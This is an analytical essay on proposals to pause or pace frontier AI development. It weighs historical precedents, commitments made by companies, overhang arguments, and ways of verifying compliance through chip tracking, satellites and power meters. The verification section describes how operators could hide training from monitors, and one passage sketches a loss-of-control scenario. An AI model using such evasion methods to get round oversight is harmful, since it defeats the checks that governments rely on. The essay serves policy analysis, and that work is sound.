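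Reading this as Anthropic breaking its word would be unfair, because most of the year that METR measured came before Amodei's September essay, in which he cited the acceleration as a reason to slow down. He had also written that pacing didn't mean halting training or technical progress. But this is also a weakness of the commitment, because no company has said how fast is too fast, so a company can double its speed and still claim to be pacing itself.

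The study does show that outside evaluators can publish findings that embarrass the company hosting them. METR wrote that Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold for automated research. METR published both findings in the month that Anthropic sold shares to the public, when the company had good reason to prefer a less critical report.

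### Would the leaders gain from a slowdown?

A slowdown would suit a leading company, and critics said so as soon as Anthropic raised the idea. In June, the blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) argued that competitors would stop developing while Anthropic continued to earn billions in revenue. Amodei lent the critics' argument some support in September when he wrote that coordinated pacing would gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". After his November essay, Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading.

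There is also evidence against the view that AI companies want a slowdown mainly to protect themselves. Amodei wants any federal law to set a minimum that states can add to, and he wants companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness. A company that mainly wanted protection would ask for a federal law that overrode stricter state laws, and for immunity from lawsuits if it complied. Mowshowitz, usually a critic of Anthropic's strategy, strongly agrees with Amodei on both points in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026). AI stocks also fell after the September announcements, though not after the November one.

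Anthropic could profit from a slowdown and still be right that the world needs one. A better test is what it will give up while its rivals carry on. So far, that amounts to some weeks of pretraining and a two-week wait per model. The biologists who signed the 1974 letter gave up two types of experiment, though only for about seven months and while their rivals held back too.

Mowshowitz's deeper objection to Anthropic's approach is that the company has to keep racing to stay at the frontier, which pushes its rivals to race as well. Amodei wants a "race to the top", in which a frontier company shows that careful practices are possible and rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He accepts that being ahead speeds up the field, and also that this strategy works to some extent for a company that isn't in front. Mowshowitz takes the second admission as a reason for Anthropic to race less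 hard.

### Those who want a full pause

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wants a full pause. So does Lifland, who would like the United States to stop AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious. The two governments would then try to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as they could without losing. Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, makes the narrower demand that every country halt recursive self-improvement and other especially dangerous capabilities, and require licences for the rest.

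Amodei still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that developers can make it safe. Martin sees a kind of fatalism in the industry behind this view. If someone is bound to invent the technology eventually, the reasoning goes, an indefinite pause looks pointless, and the most anyone can do is slow development enough to get the safeguards ready.

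Much of this disagreement depends on how long safety research will take, and neither Amodei nor Lifland can prove his estimate. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. The United States might be able to delay that long without China's agreement, so if he is right, an American law along the lines he proposes could be enough. Lifland thinks researchers need many years to learn with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe. America's lead is much shorter than that, so if he is right, the measures now under discussion are far too small, and even a well-designed American law would fail without a deal with China.

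### Which commitments bind, and which slow anything down

Judged by compliance, the record since September is fairly good, because companies have mostly done what they promised. They promised very little that limits them, however:

| Measure | Does it bind anyone? | Effect on the pace of progress |
|---|---|---|
| White House accord | No, though it now has deadlines | None intended |
| Embedded evaluators | No law requires them; two companies have agreements | None directly |
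| Anthropic's training delay | No | Two or three days, on Lifland's estimate |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | No; Anthropic calls it an experiment | Two to four weeks, if it lasts |
| Proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days | Not yet law | About two to five months, if applied to every improvement from January 2027 |
| UN declaration and Manchester Compact | No; the compact is still a proposal | None so far |

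The binding rules mostly require companies to assess and disclose risks. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents. In the United States, California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers. None of these laws limits how fast a developer may improve its models.

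Embedded evaluators may matter more than their direct effect suggests. Companies say they won't slow down unless they can check that their rivals are slowing down too, and placing evaluators inside companies is the best way of checking that anyone has tried so far. However, these evaluators cover only two companies, neither of them in China. Those at Anthropic will soon have something specific to check, since the postponed training is due to begin in January and Amodei has said he would delay it again if necessary.

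## How far do the historical cases carry over to an early AI pause?

The cases carry over only in part. A few companies make the chips that AI depends on, as a few companies once made most CFCs. Governments are competing over AI alongside companies, as governments did over nuclear weapons. But the most capable models have no full substitute, and the harm that people fear most might leave no time to react. Compliance may also become harder to check over time, whereas scientists got steadily better at detecting nuclear tests and banned gases.

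### AI beside the four main cases

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | Germline editing | CFCs, 1987 | Nuclear tests, 1963 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | A small research field | Few people with the skills | A handful of large producers | Four countries | A handful of companies, mostly American, with Chinese ones close behind |
| Commercial value | Small but growing | Small so far | Large | Little | Enormous |
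| Military value | Ignored at the time | Slight | Slight | Very high | High |
| Substitute | Weakened bacteria | Embryo screening | Other chemicals and processes | Underground tests | Existing models, for many uses |
| Verification | Scientists' own word | No outward sign | Air samples and factory checks | Detectable from abroad | Promising for large known sites, poor for small or hidden ones |
| Forbidden act | Two types of experiment | Starting a pregnancy | Making named chemicals | Exploding a bomb anywhere but underground | No agreed definition |
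| Time from warning to serious harm | No harm came | Perhaps generations | Decades | Years to decades, for fallout | Unknown, possibly months |

Among the historical cases, nuclear testing is the closest match to AI development in its value to those doing it and the rivalry between them. In 1963 the nuclear powers gave up atmospheric tests but kept underground ones. An AI pause could similarly let companies keep selling and studying their existing models while they stop training stronger ones. Huamani and Chan report that Amodei compares limits on AI to the Cold War treaties that capped missiles but left each side its deterrent.

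But a freeze would also preserve the current ranking, which suits whoever is ahead. Hans Bethe supported the 1958 nuclear test moratorium partly because he thought the United States was in the lead. American companies lead in AI now, so China has more reason than they do to refuse. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reports that China has called the companies' proposal a "Cold War tactic".

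The forbidden act is harder to define for AI than in any of the four cases. It is clear whether a bomb has exploded, but AI models improve through larger training runs, better algorithms and better data, so a rule against one of these would still allow improvement through the others. For this reason, Scher (2026) argues in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that a lasting halt would have to restrict research as well as chips.

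### RAND's four comparisons

*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), written for the research institute RAND, compares AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. Nuclear technology is dangerous, has both military and civilian uses, is very expensive to develop, and depends on materials that governments can track. The internet carried no obvious risk to human safety when it began, so its designers could largely govern it themselves. Encryption raised security worries from the start, but anyone with the knowledge could write the software, and there was almost nothing physical to control.

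Encryption is the discouraging example, because US export controls on encryption products failed to stop open-source versions from spreading. A government that tried to recall an AI model after its developer had published it would face the same difficulty. The controls also did lasting damage, because companies had built weakened products for export. In 2023 researchers found flaws linked to this practice in a radio standard that emergency services use.

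Vermeer's advice depends on how AI turns out. If it is dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on trackable hardware, an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency might work. If it poses little risk, companies can mostly govern themselves, as with the internet. If it is dangerous but cheap to build, Vermeer prefers the approach used for genetic engineering, in which trusted scientific bodies turn researchers' shared norms into rules.

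Frontier AI now fits the nuclear description fairly well, but any given capability takes less computing power to reproduce as algorithms improve. Hardware controls on a particular level of AI therefore work for a limited time, and it would be useful to estimate how long.

Vermeer wrongly treats genetic engineering as having no dual use, based on biotechnology policy at the time of Asilomar. The Soviet Union was then starting a secret biological weapons programme, so that policy was a poor guide to how governments would use the technology. The scientists kept their agreement partly by leaving military uses out of the discussion, and an AI agreement could hardly leave them out.

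Vermeer thought that a moratorium on AI was unlikely to succeed without consensus about the risks, but that an alarming incident might change this. The Hugging Face break-in has since been such an incident, though a mild one. The heads of the leading companies now largely agree about the danger, but governments do not.

### Why pause early?

Fewer organisations can probably build frontier AI today than will be able to later. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) describes how concentrated the chip supply is. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, ASML of the Netherlands alone makes the lithography machines needed to produce them, and three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use. But as algorithms improve, developers need fewer chips to reach a dangerous capability, so inspectors have more groups to watch.

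However, the tools for checking compliance are immature. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes plausible ways to meet every technical challenge it identifies, but many of the devices did not yet exist or had not been tested against a determined cheat. A pause that began tomorrow would have weaker checks than one that began in a few years. The best time to begin would be when the tools work and there are still few capable groups, and governments have a chance of acting then only if they fund the tools now.

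An early pause would also disrupt the public less. Under the kind of agreement Scher studies, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic could go on providing their existing models, so users would lose only improvements they had not yet seen. If people wait until AI does much of the world's work and then find it dangerous, they may have to switch off systems they rely on. However, investors have already valued the leading companies on the expectation of rapid progress, so even a pause now would put their money at risk.

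The most serious argument for pausing early is that the first severe harm might be impossible to undo. The deaths at Bayway, the fallout from Castle Bravo and the ozone hole left people time to act. Anthropic describes a future in which rare faults in AI models compound as the models build their successors, "growing more frequent but less understood", until people lose control. It might then be too late to impose a limit.

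Nobody has shown that this will happen, and AI incidents so far have been small enough to learn from. Sceptics can reasonably ask why governments shouldn't prepare a pause now and start it only when a specified warning sign appears. That would avoid much of the loss from an unnecessary pause if the danger never came. It would fail if the warning came too late, or if governments spent months arguing about what it meant, as they have with COVID-19. Governments have to make more of the decision in advance when the likely time between warning and harm is shorter.

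### Weak evidence and lost benefits

The evidence for catastrophe from AI is still indirect, but so was the evidence for several past limits that now look sensible. Biologists halted experiments in 1974 and American regulators banned CFC sprays in 1978, both based on a conjecture. The evidence about AI has now moved past conjecture to the precursor stage. However, the biologists gave up only a few months of work and the sprays had cheap replacements, while a long AI pause could require giving up far more. It is reasonable to demand stronger evidence for a limit that requires a larger sacrifice, so these precedents support a short or narrow AI pause better than a long and general one.

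Some people accept the danger but want to pause later, because safety research may be most useful just before a dangerous system arrives. On this view, developers should get as close to such a system as they can and then stop. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists this among the common objections to slowing down. It is a good argument if developers know how close they are, but METR's doubts about Anthropic's July models suggest that at present they don't.

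The benefits lost to a pause could be large. Grace gives the example of vaccines against strep A. American regulators banned human trials of them from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Nobody knows how many of those people a vaccine would have saved. If advanced AI would speed up medical research, some people who die during a pause might otherwise have lived.

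Much of the benefit would still come later, and people would keep finding uses for existing models in the meantime. That answer is fairly convincing for a one-year pause, but less so for the AI Futures Project's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040, which Axios' *First look* (2026) describes. Supporters of such a long delay have to believe either that the danger is very great or that the lost benefits are modest.

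### Is slowing a technology really so unusual?

Grace thinks people are wrong to see technological progress as a path the world has to follow, and lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including much medical research, nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and geoengineering. Commercial incentives are also weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial diseases were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

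Jeffrey Heninger, who studied nuclear power for AI Impacts, similarly argues that an economy can keep growing after one of its technologies stalls. No American reactor whose construction began after 1978 entered service until 2023. The rest of the economy grew anyway, though someone told in 1978 about the coming gap in reactors might have predicted a war or an economic collapse. Heninger also points out that innovation usually happens in a few cities, and that when regulation stops it there, it often does not move elsewhere. Regulators find it easier to prevent a new technology than to stop others from copying an existing one.

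These examples are good evidence that restraint can be ordinary, but weaker evidence about restraint during a race. In most of them a regulator or an ethics board controlled access, and no rival stood to gain a decisive advantage by carrying on. Nuclear and biological weapons are the main exceptions on Grace's list, and governments restrained those slowly, partially and with some secret cheating. Heninger accepts that AI research is easier to do remotely than most research and that software is easy to copy. Most of the long pauses he relies on have lasted no more than about 50 years, which is long enough for any AI pause now under serious discussion.

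### Rivals who continue

A country or company that stops alone may give the lead to a less careful competitor. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reports one expert's view that slowing the AI race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. Sandra Wachter, a professor at the Oxford Internet Institute, told Huamani and Chan that the necessary cooperation was "highly unrealistic" in today's world. She suggested that governments could instead hold AI companies accountable for the risks they create, or limit their access to electricity and water.

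Grace (2023), in *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, replies that the comparison with an arms race is misleading. One side can win an arms race, at least in theory, but the winner of an AI race might be the AI, in which case the side that built it first would not benefit. In the 2022 essay, Grace pointed out that the whole world avoids eating sand without any treaty, because almost everyone knows it is bad for them.

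Governments may disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. One that thinks the danger is exaggerated will still see an advantage in building it, and so will one that trusts its own engineers to avoid the danger. Shared evidence about the risk could therefore help an agreement as much as inspections could. The Montreal Protocol, for example, benefited from a scientific assessment that most governments accepted.

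### Would a pause only store up computing power?

Critics of a pause often argue that it would create an "overhang". During the pause, companies would keep buying chips and researchers would keep improving algorithms. When it ended, developers could use all the new chips and algorithms at once, and AI would improve in one abrupt jump instead of several smaller steps.

Suppose the computing power used in the largest training run normally quadruples each year, and a pause stops training for two years without slowing the purchase of chips. The first run after the pause could then use 16 times as much computing power as the last run before it. Without the pause, developers would have trained a model at four times the earlier scale in between, and people could have learned from its faults before the larger one arrived.

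History offers some support for this worry, since the nuclear test moratorium of 1958 to 1961 ended in a rush of new tests.

In the example, though, the model that follows the pause is no more powerful than the one developers would have had by then without it. The pause delays the increase in power and then lets developers catch up, so it takes away experience with the intermediate model rather than time. Whether that loss outweighs two years of research on existing models depends on how much researchers can learn from those models.

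A better-designed pause could also avoid most of the jump. Governments could lift it in stages, allowing perhaps a fourfold increase each year, although enforcing the stages would require the same checks as enforcing the pause. They could also limit chip production. Companies that could not train new models would probably buy fewer chips, but they would still want many to run existing models, and those chips can be used for training too. Only two of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would cap production. The objection is therefore strong against a pause that covers only training, but weaker against one that also covers chips.

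### What hardware checks can detect

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the work of enforcement into three tasks: watching the chips that inspectors know about, tracking new chips as factories make them, and finding hidden ones. They expect the third to fail first as the amount of computing power needed for a violation falls. Their unit is the H100, an Nvidia chip. The last column of the table below assumes that each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum:

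| Size of site, in H100s | Power | Visible signs | Time to do 10²⁵ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Almost none; it fits in a 12-metre container | About 8 years |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | About 10 months |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Large cooling plant on a small building | About a month |
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Hard to conceal | About 3 days |

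Satellites can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100s if nobody is hiding them. One automated classifier identified every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. If a government is hiding a site, even one with 100,000 chips is impossible to rule out completely. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, but that roughly a million would remain unaccounted for.

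This makes a strict limit harder to enforce than a loose one. Four proposals for international agreements would ban training runs above limits that range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. By outside estimates, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵. A site with 1,000 chips, which satellites would probably miss, could exceed the strictest limit in about a month. Exceeding the loosest would take 100,000 chips most of a year, but that limit would also allow models trained with about 50 times as much computation as GPT-4. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips because rogue data centres are hard to find.

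At a known site, inspectors have better options. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a power meter outside the operator's control could be used to distinguish training from inference (running a finished model for users). During training, thousands of chips compute together and then pause to exchange results about once a second, so their power use rises and falls in the same rhythm. Inference has no steady rhythm because users' requests arrive at random.

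The rhythm drifts as chips overheat or slow down, so the researchers used a sonar method for tracking a drifting signal. In simulations, it detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator wasn't hiding anything, with false alarms 1% of the time. Of the eight ways of hiding they then tried, the only one that worked was to vary the amount of work in each step enormously. This concealed up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small trials, an operator who hid this way needed 93% to 267% more computing power to train an equally good model.

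These results are encouraging, but they come from simulated data centres. The meter detects a regular rhythm, so other work with a similar rhythm can trigger it. It would also miss training that did not synchronise the chips, and it is no help at a site that nobody has found.

Baker and colleagues propose combining several independent checks. Built-in features could log what chips do, devices on network cables could record the data passing between them, and meters could measure their power use. Governments could also get information from whistleblowers, staff interviews and espionage, which they could use sooner than the technical methods. If these checks don't give enough assurance, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes switching the chips off and having inspectors confirm that they stay off. This is the most reliable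 check, but it would also remove much of the benefit of existing AI.

### When enforcement means watching people

Hardware checks can support a short pause on large training runs, but they can't stop people from discovering better algorithms. Scher cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. Computing on that scale is effectively undetectable. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers still need bigger machines to test them properly. But over several years, small discoveries could let a developer break the limit at a site too small to find.

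Scher therefore catalogues 28 ways of enforcing limits on research. Some are familiar. American nuclear plants have had resident inspectors since 1978, and the Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors interview staff. Others would be much more intrusive, such as monitoring software on researchers' computers, lie detector tests, and sting operations against people willing to join a secret project. Scher warns that some of these might be undesirable, and notes that the reliability of lie detectors for screening is unproven. Baker and colleagues warn that verification could concentrate information and power.

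Some critics conclude that a long halt would need a worldwide police state, but Heninger thinks ordinary regulation would be enough, since money and talented people would leave a field whose products nobody could sell. Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut research effort to 1–10% of its former level. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people now have the skills to advance the frontier, so inspectors would not need to watch everyone. That advantage may not last, because AI systems are taking over more of the research and are much easier to copy and hide than people.

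The objection is stronger against long pauses than short ones. A government could enforce a one-year halt on very large training runs mainly by monitoring data centres, which would intrude on few people. A halt of several decades would probably require limits on what researchers may study and publish, and its supporters should say how they would prevent abuse.

### Is Asilomar a good model for AI?

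Admirers of the 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA point out that scientists stopped voluntarily and that research resumed under sensible rules. Vermeer repeats Paul Berg's statement that laboratories "universally observed" the moratorium, though nobody inspected the laboratories. Berg believed the Asilomar conference succeeded because it focused on plausible risks that technical experts could address.

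Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, see that narrow focus as the problem. They argue that the Asilomar model lets the people who develop a technology, and stand to profit from it, decide what the public may worry about, leaving everyone else to react to choices already made. They apply this criticism to the Future of Life Institute, which held an invitation-only conference at Asilomar in 2017, produced 23 principles for AI, and called for a pause six years later. In 1974, by contrast, the halt came before the conference and gave the experts time to meet.

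At a meeting in 2000 on Asilomar's legacy, some of the original organisers and other participants agreed that the model no longer suited biotechnology, because opinion had become too polarised for consensus and commercial interests had made it harder to trust scientists to regulate themselves. Both problems are worse in AI. Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies* notes that many of the biologists worked together across universities, whereas most AI developers work for competing companies.

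Blue and Hogan's criticism fits the company heads' proposals of September 2026 better than the 2023 letter. Few of the letter's signatories ran leading AI companies, whereas Amodei wanted those companies to agree on shared standards under a waiver from competition law. Aidan Gomez, who heads Cohere, a smaller Canadian competitor, objected that the rules for such an important technology should not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Gomez has an interest in the matter too, but his objection is sound. Amodei has since asked for a law, which partly answers it.

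The residents' review in Cambridge, Massachusetts, showed that an agreement can still work when outsiders are involved. An AI pause could match precautions to danger, as the biologists did, but it should not rely on trust as they did, because too much money is at stake and too many people already suspect the companies' motives.

### Could an AI pause copy what worked before?

The 1974 letter named two types of experiment, and the Montreal Protocol named particular chemicals. An AI pause could be similarly narrow if it covered only training runs above a stated size. That limit would become outdated much faster, because better algorithms let developers do more with less computing power. The pause would also have to cover the adjustments that developers make after the main training run. One of the four proposals with numerical limits sets a separate limit for these adjustments, at a tenth of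 its limit for full training.

The end of a pause is easy to specify if it is a date, such as that of the biologists' meeting in early 1975. In a race, however, rivals can spend the pause preparing for that date. A condition, such as proof that a model is safe, avoids this problem but may never be met to everyone's satisfaction. Governments could combine the two by setting a date on which the pause lapses unless a named body finds that the danger remains.

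Research during a halt is more promising for AI than it was for recombinant DNA, where the most informative experiments were the forbidden ones. Safety researchers can study existing models and can now use them to help with the work. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of AI agents the open problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The measure of success was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. Two people closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97%, using about $18,000 of computing power. The method did not transfer cleanly to full-size models, and people had chosen the problem and the scoring. Even so, researchers would probably learn much more from a year's pause now than they would have in 2023. But research on controlling a model can also make it more capable, so someone would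 have to decide which projects may continue.

An AI pause would have to cover companies, because they do nearly all frontier training. If it applied only to federally funded work, as the recombinant DNA guidelines did, it would miss almost all of that training. The American government could bind the leading American companies by law, but not Chinese ones. However, control over chips and the machines that make them gives the United States and its allies bargaining power, as trade limits did for the members of the Montreal Protocol.

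Scheduled revision matters more for AI than for any earlier case. Reviews every four years, as under the Montreal Protocol, would be far too infrequent for a field in which leading companies release new models every few months. A limit on computing power might need revising twice a year, so legislators would have to let an agency change it within bounds they had set. The agency should be able to loosen the limit as well as tighten it. A delay as long as the NIH's in relaxing the recombinant DNA rules could do a lot of harm and lead AI developers to ignore the next warning.
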